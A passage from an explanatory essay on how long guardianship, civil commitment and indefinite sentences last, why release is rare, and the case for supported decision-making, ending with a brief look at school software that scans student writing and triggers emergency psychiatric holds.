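The narrow rule does better than the broad rule if objectors are much more likely than other residents to be badly placed, and worse if they are not. Nobody has measured whether they are. Abuse in institutions such as Winterbourne View often hurt people who could not complain effectively, so it would be rash to assume that quiet residents are safe. Assessing all objectors and a random sample of the others does at least as well as either rule in both columns. It would do worse than the broad rule only if people who do not object were more often badly placed than objectors.

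Random checks would also test how well staff can tell whether someone is content. The judge in AR's case asked how anyone would keep such people's rights under review without the safeguards. He was pleased that the council had given AR an independent advocate. BM has a social worker and an independent reviewing officer because he is a child in care, but his care order ends when he turns 18. Councils should review the care plans of adults like AR, but they also choose and pay for many of the placements.

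In 2019, Parliament passed a replacement for the safeguards, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, but no government has brought it into force. When Parliament's human rights committee raised concerns about the ruling, the care minister promised more guidance in the autumn but announced no plans for a new law, according to Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response*.

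## How long do restrictions last, and why is release rare?

An English care home's authority to confine a resident expires after a year at most, but many other restrictions have no end date. People get out of those only if someone starts a procedure to free them, and often nobody does.

| Regime | How long it lasts | How it usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency hold in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Five days or less for 63% of the people held | The legal authority runs out |
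| Longer civil commitment in the US | 14 days to a year per order, with renewals | The hospital discharges the patient or stops asking for more time |
| Guardianship in the US | Usually for life | The person dies |
| Commitment of sexual offenders in Minnesota | No fixed term | Most have not ended |
| Imprisonment for public protection in England and Wales | A minimum term, then no limit | The Parole Board releases the prisoner under supervision |

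There seem to be no national figures for the total length of civil commitments. Courts count orders, and one patient may have several in a row.

### Guardianships usually end in death

Guardianship "usually lasts a lifetime", according to *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018), a brief by two American Bar Association lawyers. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, has started to track guardianship cases but still lists how long guardianships last and how they end as unanswered questions.

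Virginia has better data than most states. *Improving Virginia's Adult Guardian and Conservator System* (2021), by the legislature's auditors, JLARC, reported that about 12,000 adults there had a guardian or conservator, nearly half of them under 45. About 30 people regained their rights between October 2018 and March 2021, which is about 12 a year, or one in every thousand. *Democracy Denied for Disabled Americans*, by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group that wants to abolish guardianship, puts the number at only 10 between 2015 and 2021, a period in which courts granted more than 4,000 guardianships. The two counts contradict each other, but restoration is extremely rare by either one.

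A low release rate doesn't prove that courts are keeping people under guardianship by mistake. Dementia gets worse, and the auditors thought most of the 12,000 would need a guardian for life. But they also suspected that some people had stayed under guardianship only because Virginia did not require courts to review their cases. If 5% (a hypothetical figure) could have managed without a guardian, releasing those 600 people at 12 a year would take 50 years.

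### How people get their rights back

The only detailed study of restoring rights to adults under guardianship is *Restoration of Rights in Adult Guardianship* (2017), by Cassidy, Teaster and Wood for the American Bar Association and Virginia Tech. The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, summarises it in *Beyond Guardianship*. Only four states could supply court data, and they had just 275 successful restoration cases over three years.

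In the typical case, the person was about 40, lived at home, had a mental illness and owned less than $50,000. A relative had been the guardian for two to five years. Very few people had dementia. The guardian asked the court to end the guardianship in 40% of cases, and the person under guardianship did so in almost as many. Usually nobody objected, which may be why 42% succeeded without a lawyer. Judges relied on a clinician's report and on testimony from people who knew the person.

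These files leave out everyone a court turned down, but North Carolina supplied the results of 223 petitions from 2010 to 2015, and about three-quarters succeeded. If most people who reach a judge win, the main obstacle probably comes earlier. Some people don't know they can ask, and others ask their guardian for help and get none. Twenty states accept an informal request, such as a handwritten note, but experts who advised the study worried that courts sometimes ignored these requests.

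Restoration is harder when the guardian objects. Petitions succeeded 33% of the time when the guardian opposed them and 50% when the guardian supported them. (These figures presumably come from the published court decisions that the study also reviewed, since they include failures.) In many states, a guardian can charge the protected person's estate for the cost of fighting the petition. A Colorado appeals court approved this, and the state legislature then barred guardians from opposing petitions brought by the protected person. A disability-rights lawyer described a case in which the client's previous lawyer testified that the client still needed a guardian, and collected a fee from the client's estate for testifying. The client still won, after several hearings.

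The standard of proof can also work against the petitioner. In eight states, a person seeking to regain their rights must present clear and convincing evidence that they should. *Addington* set that standard to protect people from wrongful confinement, but here it makes guardianship harder to end. A judge who thought a woman was 60% likely to manage on her own would have to deny her petition. Seven states require her to show only that she more likely than not qualifies, and 34 jurisdictions set no standard. In two states, she must present enough initial evidence to support her petition, and then anyone who objects must prove that she still needs a guardian.

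Seventeen states also require or allow courts to block new petitions for up to a year. This can stop a would-be exploiter from pushing someone into repeated hopeless petitions at the estate's expense, but it also delays people with good cases. One woman told the National Council on Disability that she had to prove "over and over, and over again" for six months that she could budget her money, and that getting her rights back took three years.

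Some examiners seem to expect more of people under guardianship than of other people. A court-appointed doctor concluded that a woman with an intellectual disability and diabetes still needed a guardian because she might not keep to her diet, although she had testified that she understood the risk of eating sweets. Under England's rule on unwise decisions, her eating habits alone could not have shown that she lacked capacity.

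### Constitutional limits on how long a state may wait

In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court limited confinement that has lost its purpose. Indiana had charged Theon Jackson, who was deaf, could not speak and had the mental level of a young child, with two robberies worth nine dollars in total. A court found him unfit for trial and committed him until he became sane. His doctors doubted that he would ever be fit, so this was in effect a life sentence without a conviction. The justices ruled that a state may hold a person committed as unfit for trial only for the reasonable time it needs to find out whether he will become fit. After that, it must release him or meet the ordinary grounds for civil commitment. They also required the length of any commitment to bear some reasonable relation to its purpose, but did not say how many months are reasonable.

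*Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) concerned Terry Foucha, who had been acquitted of burglary by reason of insanity. Four years later, doctors found that he no longer had a mental illness, but he had an antisocial personality and they would not say that he was safe to release. Under Louisiana law, he had to stay in hospital until he proved that he was not dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that a state that confines someone as both ill and dangerous must release him when he is no longer ill. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, a state could hold any convicted criminal with a similar personality after his sentence ended.

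### Kansas v. Hendricks

Kansas passed its Sexually Violent Predator Act in 1994. The Act applies to people who, because of a "mental abnormality" or a "personality disorder", are likely to commit "predatory acts of sexual violence". The state used it against Leroy Hendricks, who had molested children for decades and was about to leave prison. He agreed that he couldn't control his urge to molest children under stress, and a jury found that he met the test.

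The Act defines a mental abnormality as a condition that predisposes someone to commit sexual offences. The definition is nearly circular, because the offences are most of the evidence for the abnormality. The Kansas Supreme Court therefore struck the Act down for not requiring a mental illness. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). The majority consisted of Justice O'Connor and the four *Foucha* dissenters. One of those dissenters, Justice Thomas, wrote that no particular medical label was necessary as long as the state proved that the person was dangerous and had a condition that made it hard to control himself.

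The majority also ruled that the confinement was civil. If it had been punishment, Kansas could not have imposed it for crimes Hendricks had already served time for, under a law passed after he committed them. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the confinement was punishment because Kansas had given Hendricks almost no treatment. Thomas replied in part that a state may confine dangerous people even if nobody can treat them. He also relied on the Act's requirement that Kansas prove its case again every year, beyond a reasonable doubt, to keep someone confined.

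In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state need not prove a person totally lacks control, only that they have serious difficulty controlling their behaviour. *Foucha* has not been overruled, but a personality disorder can now justify confinement if the person has also committed sexual offences and has poor self-control.

### Minnesota's programme

Minnesota had a similar law from 1939 but seldom used it until 1989, when a task force recommended it for violent sexual offenders. Today, as a prisoner's sentence nears its end, the corrections department reviews the risk and may refer the case to the county attorney, who decides whether to ask a judge for commitment. People who are committed are held in locked buildings, where treatment is voluntary.

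The Minnesota Sex Offender Program held 758 people in its facilities on 7 October 2026, according to its *Client Statistics* (2026). Their average age was 54, and the oldest was 92. Courts had granted only 52 full discharges. They had also granted 160 provisional discharges, which allow someone to live in the community under supervision, and 74 people were living that way. Eric Janus, a law professor and longstanding critic of the programme who sat on a state task force about it, puts the number of people ever confined there at nearly 1,000 in *Since 2012, Minnesota has spent $1.3 billion on an illusion of safety* (2026). Subtracting those still held, living on provisional discharge or fully discharged leaves roughly 100 people, many of whom have presumably died there.

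For years, Minnesota resisted releasing people from its sex offender program. The Minnesota Legislative Reference Library's *Minnesota Sex Offender Program* (2026) records that nobody had been fully discharged by the early 2000s. When officials began considering community treatment for a few people in 2003, Governor Tim Pawlenty ordered agencies not to discharge anyone unless the law or a court required it. Governor Mark Dayton, from the other party, renewed the order in 2011.

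Several men sued, and a federal court let them represent everyone in the programme. In June 2015, after a six-week trial in *Karsjens v. Minnesota Department of Human Services*, Judge Donovan Frank ruled the programme unconstitutional. One of his main reasons was that the state did not regularly reassess the people it held, so it could not know who still met the legal test. He ordered officials to assess all of them, by then more than 700, and to reassess them every year.

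The order never took effect because an appeal court suspended it within weeks. The court reversed the ruling in January 2017, asking only whether the law was a rational way to protect the public, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Judge Frank dismissed the remaining claims in 2018, but in 2021 the appeal court told him to apply a different test to the complaints about living conditions.

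Some changes followed the lawsuit, even though the detainees lost. Experts appointed by Judge Frank urged the release of Eric Terhaar, whom the state had committed for sexual acts when he was between 10 and 14. A panel of state judges freed him without conditions in August 2016, when he was 26. This was the first unconditional release in the programme's 20 years, according to Prison Legal News' *First Unconditional Release from Minnesota's Sex Offender Program*. The legislature revised the discharge rules in 2018. In 2021, detainees ended two hunger strikes when officials agreed to discuss changes to release.

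Full discharges have since become more frequent. The Minnesota Sex Offender Program (2024) counted 25 by July 2024, the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library gives 34 by October 2025, and the total reached 52 a year later. The most likely explanation is that people who won provisional discharge some years ago have now lived outside long enough to request full discharge. Even so, the number of people inside rose from 734 across the three sites in July 2024 to 758, because the state is still committing people faster than they leave.

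### Would the people inside reoffend?

Prison Legal News' *Minnesota's $100 Million a Year Civil Commitment Program Has No Discernible Impact* cites a federal study in which 7.7% of sexual offenders committed another sexual offence within nine years of leaving prison, and a Minnesota figure of 2.8% within four years. These rates cover all sexual offenders, but Minnesota commits only those it considers the most dangerous, so they are weak evidence of how likely the 758 committed people are to reoffend.

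Two studies offer indirect evidence of how often committed men would reoffend if released. Washington State's public policy institute followed 135 men whom officials had recommended for commitment but prosecutors did not seek to commit. Almost a quarter were convicted of a new sexual felony within six years. The Minnesota researcher Grant Duwe estimated in 2014 that about 9% of a group of committed men would have reoffended sexually within four years if released, and about 28% over their lifetimes.

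Many victims never go to the police, so the true rates are higher. But if Duwe's estimate holds for everyone now confined, about 210 would eventually be convicted again and about 550 would not. Releasing everyone would therefore do serious harm, while holding everyone confines two to three people who would not be reconvicted for each one who would. Taking age into account could improve on both policies, because risk falls as people get older and 352 of the 758 are over 55.

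Wisconsin, which has a similar law, releases far more people than Minnesota. Janus reports nearly 400 full discharges there since 1994, with about 150 people still in its secure facility. He points out that the two states had almost the same rate of rape in 2024, and that comparisons between states with and without such laws find no effect on sexual violence. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if a quarter of Wisconsin's 400 had reoffended over 30 years, that would be about three people a year, too few to show up in a state's crime figures. Janus's argument about cost is better. Minnesota will spend $124 million this year, and he says a petition for release takes about three years to process, during which the state spends almost half a million dollars on each person who eventually leaves.

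The burden of proof doesn't explain the difference between the two states, because in both, anyone who opposes a full discharge must ultimately justify their opposition with clear and convincing evidence. But Wisconsin examines every detainee each year, while in Minnesota a review generally starts when the detainee files a petition. The programme's director could also file one, but Janus says this rarely happens.

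### England's sentence without an end

England and Wales tried something similar through the criminal courts. From 2005, judges could impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP) on people convicted of violent or sexual offences who seemed likely to cause serious harm. The prisoner served a minimum term as punishment, sometimes less than a year, and was then held purely as a preventive measure until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him.

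Courts imposed the sentence on more than 8,000 people, far more than ministers had expected. Prisoners needed to complete courses on their offending to persuade the Parole Board to release them, but prisons didn't have enough places. In *James, Wells and Lee v United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that holding three men past their minimum terms without access to the courses was arbitrary. Parliament abolished the sentence that year but did not change it for people already serving it.

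In March 2025, about 2,500 people were still in prison on sentences of imprisonment for public protection, according to Ministry of Justice figures. Around 1,000 had never been released, and nearly all of them were past their minimum term. The other 1,500 had been released and then recalled, which can happen to anyone on this sentence who breaks the conditions of their release, even without committing a new crime. In 2022, Parliament's justice committee called for courts to resentence everyone serving the sentence, but the government refused.

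### Why release is rare

People sometimes stay confined because they are still dangerous or unable to manage. The other reasons have more to do with how the systems work.

People who want to be released usually have to start the process themselves, from a locked building or without control of their own money. An intermediate step towards release can also be harder to win than release itself. In Minnesota, a detainee normally moves to a less secure unit first, and he must prove that he qualifies. Even after a judge approves the move, it can take years.

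Minnesota's judges and officials face the same one-sided blame as doctors who order emergency holds, but commitments there don't end automatically as the holds do. The governors' orders are unusually open evidence of this pressure, because they restricted discharges for the whole group without assessing individual risk.

Treatment often has no defined end. According to the Minnesota Sex Offender Program (2026), the judges consider a client's progress and whether he needs further treatment in a facility. A man who exercises his right to refuse treatment has no progress to show, and even one who takes part can hardly prove that it worked. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Treatment for Sex Offenses* (2026) reports that treatment in prison cut the risk of arrest for a new sexual offence by 27% over about nine years. That is worthwhile across a large group, but nobody can tell from one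 man's behaviour on a locked ward that his risk has fallen from, say, 10% to 7.3%.

Long confinement also makes people less able to live in the community. Parents die, friends drift away and skills go unused, as they did at Pennhurst. Minnesota puts people through a gradual reintegration programme because most of them have spent many years in institutions. Guardianship can have the same effect. Wood and Pogach describe a woman in her thirties in Washington, D.C., who got a guardian during a medical emergency because she couldn't consent to treatment. She recovered and wanted to leave her nursing home, but the guardian wouldn't help her plan the move, and she needed a lawyer and a court to get out.

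### Did errors correct themselves?

Burger predicted in *Addington* that doctors and relatives would bring wrongful commitments to light, and he was largely right about short confinement. In Allegheny County, hospital doctors did not ask to extend confinement for about half of the people whom emergency doctors had held. He was also partly right about relatives, since many of the guardians who asked courts to restore someone's rights were family members.

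The forecast is wrong for long confinement, as Donaldson's case and Virginia's renewal hearings showed. Concerned relatives can help most when they already have the legal power to act, but many people in long confinement have no relatives who still visit.

### What shortens confinement

Expiry dates have the best record of ending restrictions, because they free people even when nobody does anything. In 2024, for example, Parliament changed the rules for people whom the Parole Board had released from IPP sentences. Their supervision had been open-ended, and they could apply to end it only after ten years. The new law ends it automatically after a few years without a return to prison. When it took effect that November, well over 1,500 people became fully free on one day.

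Automatic expiry burdens families more when the need for guardianship is permanent. The family of someone with advanced dementia would have to pay for a new petition every few years, and a missed deadline could leave nobody with the authority to arrange care. Minnesota limits automatic expiry to younger people, who are more likely to gain skills. Volunteers of America's *Terminating or Modifying Guardianship* explains that guardianships of people under 30 that began after August 2020 end after six years unless someone files a new petition. The first of these have only just reached the six-year limit, so it is too early to know how many families will apply again.

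Automatic hearings are weaker, because a judge who sees no new evidence will probably repeat the last decision. JLARC recommended that Virginia's courts review each guardianship after a year and then at least every three years, unless the judge decides that reviews are unnecessary. The state's manual for caseworkers, DARS's *Guardianship & Conservatorship* (2024), now has a section on periodic review hearings. Waiving reviews makes sense for someone with advanced dementia, but a judge who waives them when appointing a guardian is relying on the forecast that a review is supposed to check. The state's public guardians, who serve people with little money and nobody else to act as guardian, still usually stay for the client's lifetime, according to DARS's *2025 Biennial PGCAB Report* (2025).

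Wisconsin's yearly examinations do better on this point because they produce fresh evidence before anyone goes to court. Putting the burden of proof on the state also helps, but Minnesota's experience suggests it helps little when the confined person has to start the case and then wait three years for a decision. No experiment has tested these devices, and Wisconsin and Minnesota differ in other ways, such as the attitudes of their judges and governors.

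## Can supported decision-making replace guardianship and compulsion?

Supported decision-making is one way to avoid starting a guardianship that may never end. Chosen helpers assist the person, who keeps the legal right to decide. Many disability organisations want this to replace guardianship, and a United Nations committee also wants states to end compulsory psychiatric treatment.

### How an agreement works

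The Texas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015) made Texas the first American state to write such agreements into law. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with an intellectual disability wants to run her own flat and asks her sister to be her supporter. They fill in a short form on which the woman marks which of three areas her sister may help with: food, clothing and shelter; physical health; and money. They sign it in front of a notary or two witnesses aged 14 or older, and no court has to approve it.

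The sister may then collect records such as a medical file, explain the options, and tell a doctor or landlord what the woman has decided, but she may not make the decision. She must be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. A bank or clinic that receives a copy "shall rely" on the agreement, and the law protects it from liability if it does so in good faith. Anyone who suspects the sister of abusing or exploiting the woman must report it to the state. Either sister can end the agreement. It also ends if the state finds that the sister has abused, neglected or exploited the woman, or if a guardian takes office.

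The Texas Act covers only adults who are not considered incapacitated, so it excludes the people a court would place under guardianship. An official analysis of the bill for the state legislature called the agreements an "informal alternative" that might delay guardianship or make it unnecessary. A separate rule probably matters more. It requires a Texas judge to have clear and convincing evidence that supported decision-making isn't feasible before appointing a guardian, according to *Congressional Testimony of the Center for Public Representation* (Costanzo, 2021). Costanzo directs the centre, a legal advocacy group that promotes supported decision-making.

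### Jenny Hatch's year in group homes

The best-known American case came two years before the Texas law. Jenny Hatch, a 29-year-old Virginian with Down syndrome and an IQ of about 50, worked in a thrift shop. After she had a bicycle accident in March 2012, the shop's owners, Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert, took her in. They later let a caseworker move her to a group home because they believed she could not otherwise qualify for publicly funded help. She returned that August, once the funding came through. Two days later, her mother and stepfather applied to become her guardians. According to the Press Herald, they wanted to decide where she lived, what treatment she had and whom she saw, and they thought a group home was the safest place.

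A court put her under temporary guardianship, and she spent about a year in group homes, running away from several. According to *The Justice for Jenny Trial*, her lawyers' account from the National Resource Center for Supported Decision-Making, staff took her phone and laptop and kept her from seeing friends. At first, her lawyers could meet her only if they promised not to discuss the case.

In August 2013, after a six-day trial, Judge David Pugh found that Hatch needed a guardian, but he took her wishes into account and appointed her friends Morris and Talbert for one year. She went home with them. According to the National Council on Disability, the order covered only medical and safety decisions, and it recognised a role for supported decision-making during that year and afterwards.

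Her lawyers write that she "won the right to make decisions for herself", but the judge ordered a limited guardianship with an expiry date, after which support was to take over. That may be a better model for people with similar disabilities than the Texas agreement, which a person could not use if a judge had found that they needed a guardian.

### Article 12 and the committee's reading

Much of the pressure for reform comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006. The article gives disabled people legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life" and obliges states to help them exercise it. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises, whereas mental capacity is decision-making skill, which varies from person to person.

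*General comment No. 1* (2014) sets out how the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets it. The committee reasons that everyone has legal capacity simply by being human, so poor decision-making skills can never justify taking it away. It therefore rejects tests like the one in England's Mental Capacity Act, objecting that officials apply them mainly to disabled people and that nobody can accurately assess "the inner-workings of the human mind". In its view, states must abolish guardianship, including limited guardianship, and may not keep it alongside a system of support. It also says that forcing psychiatric treatment on people, or placing disabled people in institutions against their will, violates the treaty.

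The committee later made its position stricter by broadening its definition of substitute decision-making. In 2014, the definition covered systems that remove a person's legal capacity, allow someone else to appoint the decision-maker, *and* base decisions on the person's objective best interests. This seemed to exclude guardians who had to follow the person's own wishes. The correction, *General comment No. 1* (2018), changed "and" to "or", so a system now needs only one of these features to count. Hatch's one-year guardianship would count, because it removed her legal capacity for some decisions.

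Several states had already rejected this reading. When Australia ratified the treaty in 2008, it declared that the treaty allows substitute decisions and compulsory treatment as a last resort (*Convention on the rights of persons with disabilities*, in the Dutch government database Verdragenbank). *Reservations and Declarations* shows that Canada added a reservation in case Article 12 was interpreted as requiring an end to all substitute decision-making. Ireland ratified with declarations and reservations on the same subject, according to the Irish Treaty Series' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2018). In *CRPD concluding observations Norway 2019* (2019), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities asked Norway to consider withdrawing similar declarations. The committee was still citing its 2014 comment in findings on North Korea collected by the International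 Disability Alliance (2025). The United States signed the treaty in 2009 but has never ratified it.

Scholars disagree too. *Introduction and Background*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, concludes that Article 12 requires states to support people with cognitive disabilities but may also require someone to decide for them as a last resort. Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights*, argue that a ban on involuntary treatment would damage other rights, including the right to health. The treaty's text partly supports the critics. Article 12 requires measures concerning legal capacity to last for the shortest possible time and to face regular independent review, which is an odd requirement for a supporter whom the person can dismiss at will. The committee replies that the safeguards are meant to protect people from undue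 influence by supporters.

The committee has good grounds for saying that officials test disabled people's choices but not other people's. That doesn't mean everyone is always able to decide. If a test is unreliable, the usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence or limit what the result can justify. The committee's comments also aren't binding on states.

### What countries did with guardianship

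American states have mostly kept guardianship and added supported decision-making alongside it. Delaware passed its law in 2016, after Texas, and well over a dozen other states have since done the same. New York's 2022 law requires banks and clinics to honour an agreement only if the person and their supporters have completed an approved training process. The training should help them understand their roles, but it makes agreements harder to obtain.

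The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, revised its guardianship act in 2017. As the NCD describes it, the new version rules out guardianship when technology or help with decisions would meet the person's needs. A judge who gives a guardian full powers must explain why limited powers would not be enough. A court can also authorise a single step, such as an operation or the sale of a house, without appointing a guardian. Only a few states have enacted the revised act, beginning with Maine and Washington.

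Earlier guardianship reforms suggest that changing the law may not change what judges do. Lanier's *Understanding the Gap Between Law and Practice* (2019) found that nine in ten states provide for limited guardianship, and that 37% of states prefer it or require petitioners to explain why it wouldn't be enough. Most orders are still plenary, and one study Lanier cites found limited orders in fewer than 10% of cases.

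Other countries have gone further and abolished the old form of guardianship.

| Country | Reform | What courts had to do with old orders | If someone cannot express a wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 2018 decree | Convert them into support arrangements | A judge appoints a supporter; guardianship remains for people in a coma who had not chosen one |
| Colombia | 2019 law | Review them by August 2024 | A judge appoints a supporter |
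| Spain | 2021 law | Review them within three years | A judge appoints a curator, who may act for the person in exceptional cases |
| Ireland | 2015 Act, in force from April 2023 | Discharge all adult wards of court within three years | A court appoints a representative |

All four laws still let a judge choose who will speak for someone, so how much has changed depends on what the chosen person may do. Days after Spain's law took effect in September 2021, its Supreme Court decided the case of a man whose compulsive hoarding had filled his home with rubbish. The court ended his guardianship but appointed a curator who could have the home cleaned over his objections. The judges reasoned that his disorder caused him to refuse, and that it would be cruel to leave him alone out of respect for that refusal. The curator had far narrower powers than a guardian, and the court ordered regular reviews.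 But the UN committee would surely call this substitute decision-making, because someone else chose the curator against the man's will.

Reviewing every old order takes judges away from other work, and in Ireland the High Court had some 2,000 adults to discharge. Courts can count the orders they have replaced, but that doesn't show whether people now make more of their own decisions or whether a relative with a new title still makes them. No study in any of these countries seems to compare how people lived before and after the change. Texas can't count its supported decision-making agreements because nobody has to register them.

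### Do supporters help or exploit?

The Center for Public Representation ran the first American pilot of supported decision-making, in Massachusetts, starting in 2014. Nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities chose supporters and signed agreements, and outside evaluators interviewed them over two years. The participants reported more confidence, and the evaluators found no abuse. One man persuaded a court to end his guardianship. But the pilot had no comparison group, and nine volunteers with people they trust can't show how often supporters would take advantage of someone. If one supporter in ten did, a group of nine supporters would still have about a 39% chance of including none who did.

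Bigby, Douglas and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Decision Making Support to People with Cognitive Disability*, reviewed Australian pilots and found a similar pattern. The programmes were small, participants were satisfied, and supporters for isolated people were very hard to find. The difficulty of finding supporters may limit supported decision-making most, because people with nobody to ask are the most likely to end up with a public guardian.

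Costanzo cites national survey data showing that people with guardians are less likely to live in the community, have ordinary jobs or have friends. But courts appoint guardians for people with more severe disabilities, who would probably score lower on all these measures even without guardians. She also cites research linking self-determination with the ability to resist abuse. One of those studies was a small trial of a decision-making course for women with intellectual disabilities. It may be a reason to teach the skill, but it didn't test support agreements.

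The most cited critique, Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell's *Supported Decision-Making* (2013), argues that advocates were promoting the idea with almost no evidence of how supporters behave in private. A supporter can steer a person by choosing which options to mention or by showing disapproval, and the decision is still recorded as the person's own. A supporter might therefore have much of a guardian's influence without the court supervision that guardians are under, while everyone believes that the person is in charge.

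Hatch's case shows how closely help and dependence can be connected, because Morris and Talbert employed her, housed her and became her guardians. Nothing suggests that they misused this position, and she had fought to live with them. But a similar combination of roles let the Kansas social worker in GAO's report take a woman's money. Texas amended its Act in 2017 to let a person name an alternate supporter for planning services that the usual supporter is paid to provide.

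Defenders reply that supported decision-making should be compared with the alternatives, since courts supervise guardians badly and guardians can do far more damage. As a guardian, April Parks could sell a couple's belongings, whereas a Texas supporter can't sign anything on the person's behalf. A power of attorney also gives a helper more power, usually without court supervision. Both arguments are good for people who would otherwise have a guardian. They are weaker for people who would have managed without any formal arrangement, because an agreement gives someone access to their records and a recognised position from which to influence them. The right to dismiss a supporter protects only people who notice that they are being manipulated.

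### Planning ahead for a psychiatric crisis

Planning ahead, which the committee's general comment describes as a form of support, has much better evidence behind it. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well writes down which treatments, hospitals and contacts they want in a crisis. A joint crisis plan is similar, but the patient agrees it with the clinical team, usually at a meeting run by an independent facilitator.

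Patients are much more likely to complete a psychiatric advance directive when they are offered help writing it. Swanson, Swartz and colleagues (2006), in *Facilitated Psychiatric Advance Directives*, offered about half of 469 patients in North Carolina a session with a trained helper. Of that group, 61% completed a directive, compared with 3% of those who received only information.

*Effect of Joint Crisis Plans on Use of Compulsory Treatment in Psychiatry* (Henderson, Flood and colleagues, 2004) reports the first trial of joint crisis plans, which randomly assigned 160 patients in southern England to make a plan or receive ordinary care. Over 15 months, 13% of those with a plan were detained or treated compulsorily, compared with 27% of the others.

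A larger trial, CRIMSON, did not repeat this result. *Clinical Outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment for People with Psychosis* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reported on 569 people with psychosis. Over 18 months, hospitals compulsorily admitted 18% of those with plans and 20% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients with plans reported better relationships with their clinicians. Interviews suggested that many clinicians thought they already shared decisions with patients and treated the planning meeting as a formality, so the trial may have tested plans that few people used. But a health service that adopted the plans everywhere would employ the same busy clinicians, so CRIMSON may be the better guide to the likely results.

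Reviews that combine the trials are more favourable. De Jong, Kamperman and colleagues (2016), in *Interventions to Reduce Compulsory Psychiatric Admissions*, pooled four trials with 1,102 patients and found 23% fewer compulsory admissions among people with advance statements. Molyneaux, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Crisis-Planning Interventions for People with Psychotic Illness or Bipolar Disorder*, found a reduction of 25%. The two reviews share most of their trials, including CRIMSON, so the second adds little independent support to the first.

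The strongest newer evidence comes from a French trial by Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), which tested advance directives that patients wrote with help from peer workers, people who had been through mental illness themselves. All 394 participants had been compulsorily admitted within the previous year. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* reports that 27% of the group offered this help were compulsorily admitted over the next 12 months, compared with 40% of the others, or about one fewer person admitted for every eight offered a directive. The French patients were at twice the risk of those in CRIMSON, so there were more compulsory admissions to prevent, and the peer workers didn't belong to the clinical team. The trial doesn't show which of these made the difference.

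These results are better than those for compulsory outpatient treatment. But more than a quarter of the French patients with directives were still admitted against their will, so planning reduces compulsion without replacing it.

A directive also has to remain binding during the crisis it was written for. Vermont allowed officials to ask a court to override the directives of committed patients, until a federal appeals court ruled in *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003) that this discriminated against people with mental illness. In England, a written refusal of psychiatric medication doesn't generally bind doctors once they have detained the patient under the Mental Health Act.

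Some patients want to arrange their own compulsory treatment in advance. A man with bipolar disorder might ask to be taken to hospital as soon as he stops sleeping and starts giving away money, even if he objects by then. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder*, asked 565 people with the condition about such directives, and 82% were in favour. People who volunteer for a survey may not be typical, but this result is hard to reconcile with the view that compulsory treatment always overrides the patient's will. The committee wants the person to decide when a directive takes effect, without any test of mental capacity. This approach runs into trouble if the man says during an episode that he has changed his mind, because someone must then decide which of his two instructions counts.

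### People who can't say what they want

Nobody can help a man in a coma to decide. For such cases, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities proposes that, after significant efforts to find out what he wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of his will and preferences. By that standard, if he had always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, doctors should not give him one, even to save his life.

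The committee's rule is good, though not very new. American guardians already have a similar standard, substituted judgment, which means making the decision the person would have made. English law requires anyone judging a person's best interests to consider the person's past and present wishes. The committee's rule would give those wishes more weight, but someone else would still be deciding. It also offers little guidance for someone with a profound disability from birth, who may never have expressed a view about surgery or money. Relatives can tell when that person is pleased or distressed, which helps in choosing a home but not in choosing between two cancer treatments.

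Advanced dementia is harder still, because the person does express wishes. Suppose a woman tries to leave her care home every evening to collect her children from school, although they are now in their fifties. If the home has enough staff, a supporter could walk with her until the wish passes, which is much kinder than locking the door. When nobody is free, someone has to choose between letting her walk towards a main road and stopping her. The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggests separating a person's will, meaning their settled values, from the preference of the moment, and following the will when the two conflict. The staff could then stop her, because she had never wanted to die in traffic. But this approach gives a lot of power to whoever decides what her settled values are.

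To answer the charge of discrimination, Szmukler proposes replacing separate mental health acts with a single law for everyone who can't make a decision, whether because of concussion, dementia or psychosis. Northern Ireland passed a law of this kind in 2016 but has brought only part of it into force. Such a law would not single out psychiatric patients, but the committee would still reject its test of mental capacity.

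If officials describe locking the woman in as support for her real will, they may see no need for the independent review that a guardianship or an authorised confinement is supposed to receive. Calling it guardianship or confinement would at least give her family an order to challenge.

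## What do these precedents imply for AI systems that could restrict people?

No AI system has the legal power to confine anyone, but software in some American schools already starts the process. Districts buy programs that scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they may hurt themselves or others. One program, Gaggle, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts, according to The Lewiston Tribune (2025).

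### Alerts that end in a hold or an arrest

In Polk County, Florida, officers told public school-board meetings that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts to the school safety programme over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, the state's emergency-hold law (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). That is about one hospitalisation for every seven alerts. The figures don't show how many of the 72 students were in real danger or how they fared afterwards.

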